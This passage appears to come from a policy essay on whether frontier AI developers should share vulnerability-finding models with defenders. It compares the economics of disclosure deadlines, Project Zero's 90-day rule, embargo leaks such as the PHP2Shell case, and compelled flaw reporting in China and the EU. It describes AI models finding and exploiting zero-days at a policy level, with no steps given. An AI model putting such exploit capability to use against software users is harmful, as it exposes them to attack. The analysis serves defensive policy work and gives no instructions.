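The table adds two more cases. In one, the software is a famous browser, which brings the developer much more publicity. In the other, shown in the last column, the library's maintainers have no time to review the fixes, so the chance of an attack falls only to 9.8%.

| | Famous browser | Little-known library | Little-known library, no time to review |
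|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's cost | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Expected damage avoided, all users | $3,000,000 | $3,000,000 | $100,000 |
| Developer's 1% share of that | $30,000 | $30,000 | $1,000 |
| Publicity and new customers | $250,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Developer's net result | +$80,000 | −$150,000 | −$179,000 |
| Net result for everyone | +$2,800,000 | +$2,800,000 | −$100,000 |

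The bottom row leaves out publicity, on the assumption that it mostly moves customers from one developer to another. In this example, the developer would help the browser without being told to. A duty would be worthwhile for the little-known library but would waste money on the library whose maintainers have no time, unless someone also paid for a reviewer.

Developers do more than this simple calculation predicts. Most of the open-source projects that Anthropic scanned can't have brought it much publicity. But scanning took less effort than the steps that followed, and Anthropic left much of that remaining work to maintainers. Most of the flaws it reported still have no known patch.

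The argument doesn't support every kind of sharing. A bank that scans its own private code gets much of the benefit itself and can pay for it, so there is little public-good case for giving it free access. A water utility is an intermediate case, because an attack would hurt its whole town and the utility may be unable to pay.

The argument also doesn't settle who should pay. A government could buy the scans and repairs from the developer. In *Federal Government Should Partner With Frontier AI Labs on Cybersecurity Defense*, Kertai and Castro propose $500 million in matching credits. Making the developer pay requires a further argument about responsibility.

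### Who created the risk

The moral argument for a duty is that an AI company that creates a risk for its own profit should help the people it is likely to hurt, just as a quarry owner who blasts rock should warn the neighbours and help protect their windows. Singh, in an article on Glasswing and antitrust law, says that the danger Glasswing's members guard against is "of their own making". Ji and Lohn also think that AI companies are responsible for cyber defence, along with government and other companies.

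Attackers have already used AI to discover vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's prospectus. The Next Web reports that in May, Google confirmed the first known case of a criminal using AI to find and exploit a zero-day.

The obvious objection is that the AI developer didn't write the flawed software. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that the bugs "were already there", including one in the OpenBSD operating system that people had missed for 27 years. On this view, whoever made the software is responsible. Surnow suggests governments consider treating insecure software like unsafe cars, whose makers can be liable, and notes that SolarWinds was not held liable for a 2020 attack that spread through its product.

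Software developers and AI developers both contributed to the risk, because a flaw does little harm if nobody can find it, and a system that finds flaws can do little against sound code. The OpenBSD flaw was just as bad in 2016 as in 2026, but by 2026 it was far easier to find. AI developers are therefore partly responsible for the recent increase in risk, which early access is meant to offset.

Some software makers bear more responsibility than others. A commercial vendor sold the product and can usually afford to repair it, while a volunteer maintainer gave the code away and may have earned nothing from the companies that built on it. It would be unfair for an AI company that charges for its model to leave the whole problem to that volunteer. A small water utility has an even stronger claim to help, since it usually wrote neither the software nor the model.

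A developer might also argue that attackers would soon have had the capability anyway. Schneier on Security notes that the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos Preview. R Street cites tests by the security startup Aisle in which all eight models, including one with only 3.6 billion active parameters, detected a FreeBSD flaw that Mythos Preview had made famous. But Aisle gave the models the relevant code, and finding a flaw there is much easier than searching a whole operating system for one.

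If a rival would have released an equal model two months later, the first developer is responsible for roughly two months of extra risk. It therefore owes less, but it still owes something. Every developer could use the others as the same excuse, although together they created the whole risk. A duty that covered all of them would avoid this problem.

The moral argument applies most strongly to developers that make dangerous capabilities widely available. Letting only vetted defenders use a model adds little to the risk unless somebody steals it, whereas publishing the weights, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, adds much more. A duty that covered only American companies with closed models would therefore miss some of the developers most responsible for the risk.

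### The case for leaving it voluntary

The Internet Governance Project, a research group at Georgia Tech, argues that voluntary distribution already works. It says operators have a strong interest in protecting their own networks, and that they used Glasswing to find and patch flaws without waiting for a government office. Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) says Glasswing had helped uncover more than 100,000 vulnerabilities by October. Mosk's results support this argument for large software companies, but not for utilities. The Internet Governance Project itself says Glasswing's "club governance" needs to evolve.

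It also warns against sending everything through a central government clearinghouse. Its evidence is Automated Indicator Sharing, an American programme for exchanging technical signs of attacks. Participation fell 65% from its 2020 peak, and by 2024 only 18 federal and 87 other participants remained. One private platform supplied 89% of the public collection. Operators often ignored the government's feeds because they lacked the context needed to act on them.

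This is a good reason not to build a duty around a central feed of raw findings. But it is weak evidence for voluntary sharing, because private companies joined that programme voluntarily, with legal protection from liability.

R Street objects to tiered access whether a company or a regulator runs it. It argues that large firms can afford the lawyers and lobbyists needed to get access, while smaller firms lose out, and that money moves from research to compliance. Its main examples are Glasswing and the first release of GPT-5.5-Cyber, which both favoured large companies. But no law required either developer to choose those partners, so the examples are evidence against voluntary sharing at least as much as against regulated access.

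R Street would let the market decide who gets the strongest tools. That would help a bank with its own engineers, but attackers could buy the same tools on the same day. In the game by Landolt and colleagues, giving both sides the better model reduced the defender's chance of finishing first. R Street answers that attackers already have comparable models, an argument that became much more convincing once Z.ai published GLM-5.3.

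Compliance costs are a fair concern. Only a few companies train frontier models, so a duty limited to them would not apply to most AI startups. The paperwork for recipients is the bigger worry, since a long form may deter a small utility.

A duty might also discourage companies from building defensive tools. After the government's intervention in June, the cloud analyst David Linthicum told Fortune (2026) that such actions have a "chilling effect" on research and that OpenAI might hesitate to ship its next model. Yet by August OpenAI was offering GPT-5.6-Cyber, and Google launched Fairwind in September. The episode is only indirect evidence about a duty to share, because a sudden order differs from a permanent duty.

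Mosk gives another reason to doubt that developers would stop. Mythos Preview's ability to find flaws came from better reasoning about code and greater autonomy, not from training specifically for that task. A developer could hardly avoid a duty by making its main product worse at programming, though it could more easily decide not to build a specialist tool like Google's CodeMender. A law could reduce the risk of developers abandoning such tools by applying to any model with enough measured ability, whatever its label, and by letting developers charge recipients who can afford to pay.

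*Giving Cyber Defenders First Access to Frontier AI Security Models*, from the software industry trade group BSA, proposes a compromise, a voluntary phased rollout with defined roles, clear criteria and an understandable process. This would make selection less arbitrary. But BSA wants the strongest tools to go first to the "most capable and impactful" defenders. Although that makes sense for widely used software, trailing defenders would get them last, and a developer could still decline to take part.

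### Whether early access gives favoured companies an advantage

Singh warns that Glasswing could violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the American law against agreements that restrain trade. Singh's concerns are that dozens of powerful companies exchange information in private, and that members get to secure their products while their competitors can't. The Internet Governance Project replies that US antitrust agencies have long accepted properly designed exchanges of technical threat data. This largely answers the concern about information, but not the one about competitors.

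Singh gives the example of Google, which could secure its browser before rivals could secure theirs. Browsers are a poor example because Apple and Microsoft were also launch partners and Mozilla tested the model. Many smaller browsers use Chromium, the open-source code behind Google's Chrome, and can adopt its fixes.

Singh's point about security companies is stronger. CrowdStrike got the model at launch while many smaller competitors did not, and finding weaknesses is part of what such companies sell. Surnow reports that shares in CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks rose in the months after the announcement. But shares in SentinelOne, Okta and Fortinet, which were not launch partners, also rose, so investors may have expected more demand for security in general. Mosk measured vulnerabilities, not sales, and there is still no good evidence that early access changed any company's market share.

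The advantage over foreign companies is better documented, since Mosk's main comparison was with Chinese companies. It also affects people outside China, many of whom use Lenovo laptops and Tenda routers. Surnow expects small and foreign firms to suffer most from AI-powered attacks, and thinks the cost of security could become another barrier to entering a market.

A duty could reduce these advantages or make them permanent, depending on how the law chose recipients. If it named the largest software suppliers, today's partners would gain a legal right to get access first. Published criteria that smaller competitors could meet would weaken that advantage. Surnow also suggests that AI companies or trusted third parties scan small firms' networks, so that the firms don't need direct access to the model. This would help firms that can't pass the vetting, but several competing providers should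 be able to offer it so that a few approved ones don't gain a new source of power.

Singh recommends that Glasswing ask the US Department of Justice for a business review letter stating in advance whether the department intends to challenge a joint project. The department issued several quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic. A review could limit how long access stays exclusive, and check that partners use the model only to protect their systems and not to improve what they sell. That last condition would be hard to apply to CrowdStrike, because it sells protection. It would be simpler to let its competitors qualify for the model on the same terms.

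## Lessons from coordinated disclosure, Project Zero and embargoes

People who find software flaws have argued for decades about whom to tell first, and they reached a workable answer with little help from the law. The finder tells whoever can repair the flaw, allows a fixed time, and then publishes. These deadlines made large companies repair their software faster. Telling a wider group early has worked less well, because the group usually leaves out important defenders and its members quite often leak the information.

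### From secrecy to a 45-day deadline

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) opened at Carnegie Mellon University in 1988, after a self-copying program called the Morris worm had disrupted much of the early internet. Researchers reported flaws to CERT/CC, which told vendors privately and published a warning once there was a fix. Many researchers came to dislike this arrangement, because a vendor could ignore a report for a year with few consequences while its customers did not know they were exposed.

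In 1993 Scott Chasin started Bugtraq, a mailing list where people came to post full details of security flaws, often without waiting for the vendor. This practice, known as full disclosure, shamed vendors into acting, but it also gave attackers the details as soon as they were posted. In 2001 Scott Culp of Microsoft's security response centre criticised the practice as "information anarchy".

CERT/CC had taken a position between the two in October 2000. Vendors would still get private notice, but they would no longer choose the publication date. CERT/CC would publish each flaw 45 days after the first report whether or not the vendor had a fix, with exceptions for unusual cases such as attacks already under way.

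People now use "coordinated disclosure" for approaches with and without a deadline. Microsoft popularised the term in 2010 for a version in which the finder of a flaw normally waits for the vendor's fix. A statute that relies on the term should specify whether the finder may publish if a deadline passes without a fix.

### Why a middling deadline does best

Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu make the economic case for a disclosure deadline in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2008). In their model, a vendor decides when to release a patch, and a body acting for the public, such as CERT/CC, decides when to publish the flaw. The vendor saves money by working slowly, while its customers bear most of the damage from attacks in the meantime, so without a deadline it patches later than would be best for everyone. Publishing at once would hurry the vendor but expose every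 user until the patch arrived. The best publication date therefore usually falls between immediate disclosure and the date the vendor would choose for its patch.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that a patch delivered on day $t$ costs the vendor $36 million divided by $t$, because rushing is expensive. The patch then costs $600,000 on day 60 and $200,000 on day 180. While the flaw is secret, the few attackers who know of it do $10,000 of damage a day. If somebody publishes the flaw before a patch exists, the damage rises to $200,000 a day. The vendor bears a ninth of all damage, through lost customers and reputation.

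With no deadline, the vendor picks the day that minimises its own costs:

$$\frac{36{,}000{,}000}{t} + \frac{10{,}000\,t}{9}$$

Counting only a ninth of the damage gives an answer of day 180, while counting all of it gives day 60, the best day for everyone together.

A deadline changes the vendor's choice because publishing the vulnerability would raise the vendor's own losses from about $1,100 to about $22,000 a day. The vendor therefore finishes the patch on the deadline if the deadline is later than about day 40. If the deadline is earlier, the vendor misses it, because speeding up would cost more than the vendor's share of the extra damage.

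| Date of publication | Vendor patches on | Cost of the patch | Damage from attacks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once | Day 40 | $0.89m | $8.05m | $8.94m |
| Day 20 | Day 40 | $0.89m | $4.25m | $5.14m |
| Day 45 | Day 45 | $0.80m | $0.45m | $1.25m |
| Day 60 | Day 60 | $0.60m | $0.60m | $1.20m |
| Day 90 | Day 90 | $0.40m | $0.90m | $1.30m |
| Only after a patch | Day 180 | $0.20m | $1.80m | $2.00m |

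Deadlines of 45, 60 and 90 days do almost equally well here. A deadline that is much too short does far more harm than one that is much too long, because the vendor misses it and users are left exposed. Different numbers would change the best deadline, but a short one will always be dangerous if the vendor cannot speed up.

The argument also has some empirical support. Arora, Telang and two colleagues (2010) found that publishing a vulnerability made the vendor about two and a half times as likely to release its patch at any given moment. In the 2008 model, a longer secret period did not always produce a better patch, although long secrecy is commonly defended on the grounds that vendors need the time to write a good one.

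### How Project Zero made 90 days the norm

Google founded Project Zero in 2014 to find flaws in widely used software, much of it made by other companies. For more than a decade before that, Google's researchers had let vendors decide when to publish flaws. Many fixes took over six months, and some vendors never fixed the flaw, according to Project Zero's policy guide (Google Project Zero, 2019).

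Project Zero adopted a 90-day deadline and stated it in every report. No law or contract obliged Microsoft or Apple to meet it, so the team could enforce it only by publishing the flaw. A vendor that missed the date would have to explain to its customers why it hadn't fixed a flaw that a rival's researchers had privately reported three months earlier.

Project Zero's deadlines depended on its willingness to enforce them against any vendor. The team applies the same process to flaws in Google's own Chrome and Android. It doesn't normally give Google's product teams an early look at flaws in other companies' software, even when Google uses that software. If a vendor declines to fix a flaw, Project Zero immediately publishes the details and its assessment of the vendor's answer. It says that vendors have since assessed its reports more carefully. For flaws that attackers are already exploiting,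 the deadline is seven days.

iTnews' *Google's Project Zero firms up 90-day disclosure policy* reports that vendors and other researchers criticised the strict rule soon after the team began. The best-known dispute came in January 2015, when Project Zero published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft's scheduled patch. Chris Betz of Microsoft wrote that the decision felt like a "gotcha" and that customers might suffer for it. It's hard to see how publishing two days early helped users, and Project Zero changed the rule the next month. MacRumors' *Google Relaxes Project Zero Bug Disclosure Policy* (2015) reports that vendors got a 14-day grace period and that deadlines would no longer fall on weekends or public holidays. A vendor gets the extra days only if it commits to shipping the fix within them.

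Compliance has been high. Project Zero had set 90-day deadlines for 2,131 flaws by 29 July 2025 and had published only 95 of them before users could get a patch, so vendors met the rule 95.5% of the time. Since the grace period began, the rate is 96.9%:

| Outcome for 1,927 flaws since February 2015 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed within 90 days | 1,629 | 84.5% |
| Fixed in the 14-day grace period | 238 | 12.4% |
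| Published without a patch | 60 | 3.1% |

The grace period explains much of the improvement. The totals imply that Project Zero published 35 of its first 204 flaws without a patch, or about 17%. Since then, vendors have missed the original 90-day deadline almost as often, about 15.5% of the time. A regulator reading such figures should ask whether "on time" includes extensions.

The stronger evidence for the deadline is the contrast with the years before it, when fixes often took six months. Project Zero also reports that one vendor's response time improved by 40% over seven years and that another released security updates twice as regularly. These are Google's figures about its own policy, but they agree with what Arora and colleagues found. They mostly describe companies with paid security teams. Project Zero has also sent reports to dozens of open-source projects, but its published rates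 don't separate them. It also accepts that some vendors handle its reports before those that carry no deadline, so some of its faster fixes may have delayed fixes for bugs that other people reported.

### Adding time for installation

Under the first version of its rule, Project Zero considered a flaw resolved when the vendor released a patch. In 2020 it tried publishing every flaw on day 90, even if the vendor had fixed it earlier, hoping that vendors would patch sooner to give their users time to install the fix. According to Willis (2021), who helps run the team, vendors didn't noticeably speed up, and they kept objecting to publication before most users had the patch.

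Project Zero then separated the two periods. Vendors now have 90 days to write the patch, and if they meet the deadline, the team withholds technical details for 30 days after the patch is released so that users can install it. In an example from Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, a vendor patches on day 47 and the details come out on day 77. A vendor that misses the deadline loses the 30 days, so the rule also gives vendors a reason to patch on time.

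Willis acknowledged that the extra month without details would make it harder for defenders to judge their risk, test the patch or write rules to detect attacks. He also expected to shorten both periods over time and thought 84 and 28 days likely for 2022. That didn't happen, and the team's public list, Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency*, still gave Apple 90 days for flaws reported on 30 October 2026. It has proved hard to shorten a deadline that the whole industry is used to, which a legislature might consider before setting a long one.

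In July 2025 Project Zero began trying to shorten the delay between a supplier writing a fix and its customers releasing it to users. A chip maker, for example, may pass a fix to phone manufacturers, who then take months to include it in their own updates. Willis (2025) calls this the "upstream patch gap". Project Zero now announces each report within about a week of sending it to the vendor. The notice names the vendor and the product and gives the dates of the report and the deadline, but no technical details. A phone manufacturer can then ask its supplier about the fix instead of waiting to hear. Google applied the same policy to Big Sleep, its AI system for finding vulnerabilities.

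Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, had mixed feelings about this. Willis argued that such a notice was an alert and wouldn't materially help attackers, because everyone already knows that complex software contains flaws. His argument was reasonable in 2025, but it is less convincing now that an attacker can point an AI model at the product named in the notice, and the PHP case is a good reason to worry.

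### Circles that hear early

A vendor's patch often isn't enough by itself. Security companies need time to prepare ways to detect attacks, and other companies may have to build the patch into their own products. Vendors and the people who find vulnerabilities have therefore often told selected organisations about them under embargo before telling the public.

Microsoft set up its Active Protections Program in 2008 to give security companies details of flaws shortly before its monthly patches. In March 2012, exploit code based on material Microsoft had shared with members appeared on a Chinese website, and Microsoft expelled a Chinese member, Hangzhou DPTech, for breaking its confidentiality agreement. Microsoft investigated another possible leak in 2021, after attacks on its Exchange email servers surged just before the patch came out.

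The same suspicion arose in July 2025, when attackers broke into SharePoint servers the day before Microsoft released its first patches, after members had received advance notice. Bloomberg reported that Microsoft was investigating whether one of them had passed on the details. Nobody has publicly proved a leak in 2021 or 2025. But Microsoft stopped sending exploit code in advance to companies in countries that require them to report flaws to the government, including China. Those members now get a written description when the patch comes out. The programme survives, presumably because security companies that are warned early can protect many customers, but Microsoft took 17 years to adjust what members received to the risk that they would have to pass it on.

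Linux distributors coordinate security fixes through a private mailing list called linux-distros. Such a list is an obvious target because it describes flaws that haven't been fixed. The distributors closed its predecessor, vendor-sec, in 2011 after an intruder broke into it. The current list has long limited embargoes to 14 days, which limits how long a leak can expose a secret flaw and prevents a slow member from holding up the rest.

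Fourteen days would be far too little time to do all the work of repairing something like the PHP flaw. The limit works because the people writing the fix can do most of that work before they tell the list, whose members mainly need to package and test it. This suggests that a duty to share findings should have two stages. The maintainer would get the report first and have months to repair the flaw, and the wider circle would be told only once a fix was nearly ready.

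### Who was left out of Heartbleed and Spectre

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, the free software that encrypts much of the web's traffic. A Google researcher and the Finnish company Codenomicon found it separately within days of each other in 2014. Google, Cloudflare and Akamai had repaired their servers by the time OpenSSL announced the flaw on 7 April. Amazon Web Services, Yahoo and Cisco found out with everyone else, and for a while strangers could read Yahoo users' passwords. There were no public criteria for which large companies were told early, and it seems to have depended mostly on personal contacts.

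Spectre and Meltdown were flaws in the design of processors. Project Zero told Intel and other chip makers about them in June 2017 and waited 216 days to publish, the longest exception it has listed. It has extended deadlines in only 10 of 2,103 cases. The embargo was understandable, since operating systems, browsers and cloud services all needed changes. Intel and its partners told the largest providers of these about the flaws.

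Smaller cloud companies learned of the flaws when the public did, in January 2018, and had to share information in an improvised chat group. Intel hadn't told the US government's cyber emergency team either, although the press reported that it had told some Chinese customers, including Lenovo. CERT/CC, which had started the practice of disclosure deadlines, had so little notice that it first advised replacing the processor, though it soon changed this to installing updates. The embargo ended six days early because outsiders had noticed unusual changes to Linux and worked out roughly what they were for.

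Project Zero refuses by default to share its reports with third parties, including organisations that a flaw affects. It has seen such sharing lead to leaks and slower patches, and the criteria for who gets included have been inconsistent. Its long experience with embargoes makes this a strong warning. But if only the vendor is told, a hospital or a small cloud company learns of the flaw on the day of publication, at the same time as attackers. The early notice that Project Zero introduced in 2025 is partly an attempt to help such organisations without choosing among them.

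### How the PHP embargo ended

PHP's maintainers had no outside deadline when their first attempt to fix the more serious PHP2Shell flaw stalled. The PHP Foundation calls that delay "a structural failure", and the security team now allows decisions by majority instead of consensus. The 71 days the maintainers took after Calif's report were well within the usual 90-day deadline. *How the security community found the PHP flaws* (Krazit, 2026) describes the work up to that point as in some ways a model of how researchers and AI companies can cooperate, but says the process broke down at the end.

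By October, close to 100 vendors were working under the embargo, according to Nils Adermann, a member of the foundation's board. They had planned to publish on 22 October (The Hacker News, *PHP Issues Emergency Patches for Two Critical PHP2Shell RCE Flaws*, 2026). The leak came on 20 October, and the forum user who broke the news did not know of any restrictions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. The team moved the release forward to 14:00 UTC the next day. Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline that Wednesday (Greig, *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, 2026).

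One recipient, Chainguard, which sells secured versions of open-source software, published repaired PHP packages at 07:41 UTC, more than six hours before the agreed time, while other distributors were still preparing theirs. Barnes (2026) reports in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* that the company's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, defended the early release by saying that much was already public, that other security vendors had confirmed exploits in the wild, and that disclosure guidelines allow early release in that case. He made the packages available to everyone and says he immediately notified the group.

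Adermann disputes most of this. He says vendors had reported only probing and attempts to exploit the flaw, with no confirmed success, and that Chainguard acted without any contact with the PHP team. The 17 October attempt, which InfoQ says Amazon recorded, fits both descriptions. Barnes sides with Adermann, arguing that no embargo would last if probing were enough to end it, because somebody is always probing.

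Barnes seems right that the PHP team should have made the decision. Chainguard's release also gave attackers a repaired package to study, which put everyone waiting for another distributor at some risk. But Barnes gives too little weight to another of Lorenc's reasons. On 16 October, one of the original researchers told Chainguard that something was coming in PHP. Lorenc says his company found the same issue that night, using its own tools and a frontier model with a basic prompt to look for bad vulnerabilities in PHP. It got the full details the next day and confirmed that some of its findings matched.

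Lorenc has a commercial interest in this story, but if it is accurate, attackers who read the leaked news on 20 October could have done the same thing before the release the next afternoon. Once a product's name leaks, an embargo may now last only hours, even if no other details get out. Project Zero publishes roughly the same information in its early notices, although attackers can also infer from a rumour of an emergency that the flaw is serious.

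A duty to share findings would create many embargoes, and the PHP dispute shows what the rules for them should settle in advance. The rules should name the person who can bring a release forward, state whether exploitation includes attempted attacks or only successful ones, and require every recipient to use the same release time unless that person changes it. They should also provide a way to reach volunteers and forum users who know some of the details but have not signed an agreement.

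Even a perfectly kept embargo wouldn't have protected most PHP servers on the first day, because PHP fixes take longer to reach a server than a browser update takes to reach a laptop. A browser's maker can send an update straight to its users, while a PHP fix often passes through a distributor or a hosting company first. *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026) discusses the reasons for this delay with one of the people who coordinated the fixes.

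### What AI does to the 90-day rule

The 90-day rule assumes that few attackers will find the same flaw while the vendor repairs it. Project Zero expected some to, and gave this as a main reason for having deadlines. The two separate discoveries of Heartbleed show that rediscovery happened long before AI, but AI models probably make it much more common, since anyone can run a similar model over the same public code.

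The matching reports that Calif and OpenAI sent PHP on the same day are a slightly weaker example than they seem. OpenAI's programme for open-source projects had just taken PHP on, so it isn't surprising that both were examining the same code at the same time, and Chainguard had a tip. The case shows how quickly people find a flaw once they know where to look, but it is weaker evidence of how often they find one unprompted.

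When attackers rediscover flaws more often, a long secret period becomes more dangerous, which is a reason to shorten the deadline. In the invented example above, suppose AI raises the damage from secret attacks from $10,000 a day to $40,000. A 90-day deadline then costs $4 million and a 40-day deadline costs $2.5 million. But a 30-day deadline costs $4.1 million, because the vendor still won't finish the patch before about day 40, leaving users exposed for ten days. If AI also cut the cost of patching to a quarter, the vendor would finish within about 20 days, and a much shorter deadline would become safe. So the right deadline depends at least as much on how fast the recipient can repair flaws as on how fast attackers can find them.

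AI also weakens the argument that publication does little harm. Project Zero maintains that publishing a few unfixed flaws has a neutral short-term effect on attackers. Its reports usually describe one part of a longer attack, and only strong attackers, who could find other flaws anyway, have had the skill to turn that part into a reliable attack. High prices suggest that finished attacks were scarce. Pesoli and colleagues cite a broker that offered $5 million to $7 million for iPhone zero-days in 2024.

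A model that can build exploits removes some of that scarcity. A mediocre attacker with a detailed report of an unfixed flaw could ask a model to build the exploit. The threat to publish would then put more pressure on the vendor, but publishing would also do more harm to users. The 30 days allowed for installing a patch also protect users less than they did. Project Zero has long said that a public source-code patch is usually equivalent to disclosure, because skilled attackers can read it. GLM-5.3's Firefox exploits show that an open-weight model can now do this cheaply.

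The number of reports is probably the biggest problem. Project Zero set deadlines for about 2,100 flaws in its first eleven years. Anthropic had reported more than twice as many to open-source maintainers by November 2026, and most still had no known patch. Publishing every overdue report to put pressure on maintainers would give attackers many targets and embarrass volunteers who had no more time to give. A deadline works on a company that has chosen not to hire more engineers, but it can do little to a project with one part-time maintainer, except perhaps persuade the companies that depend on the project to pay for help.

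Lorenc says Chainguard has been handling hundreds of disclosures a day for three months. At that rate, only exceptional flaws can have embargoes with individually negotiated dates and nearly 100 participants.

Mosk found that large vendors' repair times had not grown even as discoveries doubled, so Project Zero's old plan to shorten disclosure periods gradually would suit them. Pesoli and colleagues expect reports that come with evidence and a tested patch to become more valuable as bare reports become easy to produce. A rule could therefore start the disclosure period only when the maintainer has a reproducible report and a proposed fix, so that finders could not use a deadline to make someone else check their work.

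Hathaway proposes a coordinated repair effort that would go further and include emergency response organisations and sustained investment in automated repair, according to the abstract on Schneier's blog. Such coordination might have helped PHP's users on 21 October, but it would also mean that more people know about unrepaired flaws, which is how embargoes have usually failed. Investment in repair doesn't have that drawback, and it would make every deadline easier to meet.

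### Why a model is different from a flaw report

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* by O'Brien, Ee and colleagues (2024) is an early attempt to apply these lessons to AI. It proposes that a US government coordinator receive reports of dangerous new AI capabilities, from developers and others, and pass the important ones to agencies that could prepare defences before the public learned of them. Some of the reporting could be mandatory. In one worked example, a model is found before release to be good at cyberattacks, and the government and developers then use the model to protect critical infrastructure.

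Most of their scheme involves sharing information about a capability. This is fairly close to reporting a flaw, because the information stops being sensitive once defenders have prepared or the model is public. The comparison does not extend to a duty to share the model itself.

An embargo on a flaw report has a natural end, because criminals gain nothing from reading the report once everyone has installed the fix. A defender's head start with a vulnerability-finding system has no such end, because after helping to repair a thousand flaws, the system can look for more in software that nobody had thought about when access began. The decision to end the head start therefore has to rest on a judgement about what attackers can already get, as the earlier discussion of its length proposed.

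The right recipients are also much harder to identify for a model than for a software fix. Only PHP's maintainers could accept the PHP fix, and a limited number of distributors had to package it, whereas a model is useful to anyone with software to defend. Heartbleed's finders missed Amazon and Yahoo even though they could tell from the flaw who was exposed, so a developer choosing among hundreds of thousands of possible recipients will miss some that matter.

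A leak also has different consequences. PHP's team responded to its leak by releasing the fixes a day early, but a developer whose weights have leaked has no equivalent step, because it can't repair the world's software overnight. A model that runs only on the developer's computers is in one way easier to control than knowledge of a flaw. The developer can cut off a recipient who misuses the model and check the logs to see what happened, whereas nobody can make a person forget a vulnerability. Hosted access is therefore closer to a safe circle than Microsoft's programme was, as long as the developer keeps the weights secure. The recipient will still know about any flaws it has already found, and the ordinary rules of disclosure need to cover those.

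The last difference matters most to whether a law is necessary. Project Zero could enforce a norm by itself because it held information that vendors wanted kept quiet. Only the developer holds a restricted model, so an outside group cannot threaten to publish it, and nobody would be safer if it could. The group could publicise a developer's refusal to help water utilities, but that is a weaker threat than publishing the details of an unpatched flaw in a company's main product. The success of the 90-day rule is therefore good evidence that developers could follow a private norm on sharing findings, because Google, Calif or a university can find the same flaws and set a deadline. It gives much less reason to expect a private norm on access to models.

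## What happened when the law compelled sharing with governments

China and the European Union both require companies to tell a government about certain security flaws, often before a fix exists. China's rules have put those reports within reach of organisations that hack for the state. The European duty is much narrower, and it began only in September 2026, so it is too early to judge its results. The United States relies mainly on voluntary reports, but its agencies find and buy flaws themselves and use a formal process to decide which ones to reveal.

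### China's two-day rule

Three Chinese authorities, including the industry and police ministries, issued the rules in July 2021, and they took effect that September. *Sleight of hand*, a study for the Atlantic Council (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), explains that a company doing business in China must report a flaw in its own products, or in products it uses, to the industry ministry within 48 hours of discovering it. Few companies can repair a flaw in two days, so the ministry usually learns of it while attackers could still exploit it.

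The rules also bar researchers from publishing a flaw before a patch is available, unless they coordinate with the product's owner and the ministry, and from publishing exploit code or exaggerating a flaw's severity. They also may not give unpublished details to anyone abroad except the product's maker. A researcher in Shanghai can therefore tell Microsoft about a Windows flaw but can't warn a German hospital that runs Windows. Telling the maker usually brings the flaw to the ministry as well, because a maker that does business in China must report it within 48 hours.

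An early test came in late 2021, when an engineer at Alibaba's cloud division found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free tool that a huge number of programs use to log their activity. The engineer told the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains Log4j, as coordinated disclosure would recommend. But because Alibaba had not promptly told the industry ministry, the ministry suspended an information-sharing partnership with the cloud division for six months. The penalty was mild for such a large company, but it showed other companies that telling the maintainer was not enough.

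### How strong the evidence of misuse is

The concern about China's rules is that reports first sent to a civilian ministry can reach an intelligence service and a military contractor. The ministry must share the reports with the police ministry and with CNCERT/CC, the national emergency response team, which gives partner organisations access to its own database. Cary and Del Rosso found that these partners include an office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service; Topsec, a military contractor with links to the hack of the American health insurer Anthem; and a university centre that researches both attack and defence.

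This is good documentary evidence that organisations involved in hacking can see the reports, but the evidence that they use them is less direct. Microsoft saw China-based groups use more zero-days after the rules took effect and called the rules a "likely" cause. Cary and Del Rosso caution that less than a year of data is too little to establish a trend. China had also been building up its hacking capability in other ways since 2017, so zero-day use might have risen anyway.

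CNCERT/CC's public database of flaws in industrial control systems, which run factories and utilities, added a few hundred flaws a year from 2018 to 2020 but only ten in 2022. If the ministry had been passing reports to the manufacturers, the flaws should have appeared in the database once patches came out. One foreign company also told the researchers that it was reporting its own flaws to the ministry and getting no reports from others in return. The drop and the company's account suggest that some manufacturers never heard about flaws in their products, although rivalry between the agencies running the databases could explain part of the drop.

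In 2017 the security firm Recorded Future found signs that the Ministry of State Security had delayed publishing serious flaws in its voluntary database so that its hackers could use them. Insurance Journal (2025) describes leaked chats in which employees of the Chinese security firm i-Soon discussed a request to the police ministry for zero-days from a hacking contest. Both cases make misuse of the compulsory reports more believable, but neither involved those reports.

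USCC's *China’s Cyber Capabilities* (2022), from a commission that advises the US Congress, states as fact that the Ministry of State Security exploits flaws submitted to the government. Recorded Future's *China’s Zero-Day Pipeline* concludes more cautiously that the rules, together with contests and contractors, "likely" sustain one of the world's largest reserves of exploitable flaws. The more cautious conclusion fits the public evidence better, because Cary and Del Rosso do not trace any individual flaw from a compulsory report to an attack.

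It is also unclear how much the rules added to what the intelligence service already had. By 2023 it had 151 partner companies, which together had to supply at least 1,955 flaws a year under their membership terms.

The rules may have helped some Chinese defenders. A team under the industry ministry helps makers of mobile apps fix their products, and security companies with access to the reports could start detecting attacks before a patch came out. Cary and Del Rosso could not confirm that the companies have this access.

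### Europe's narrower duty

The reporting duty in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act began on 11 September 2026, as planned. It applies to manufacturers that sell software or connected devices in the EU. Markovic (2026) reports in *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, opened the reporting platform the same day.

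Manufacturers must report severe security incidents and "actively exploited" flaws. A flaw counts as actively exploited if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. If an AI model finds a flaw that nobody has exploited, the manufacturer doesn't have to report it, so the duty presumably wouldn't cover most of the flaws that Anthropic has reported to open-source projects.

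ENISA's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists what a report about an exploited flaw must contain at each stage:

| Deadline | Required information |
|---|---|
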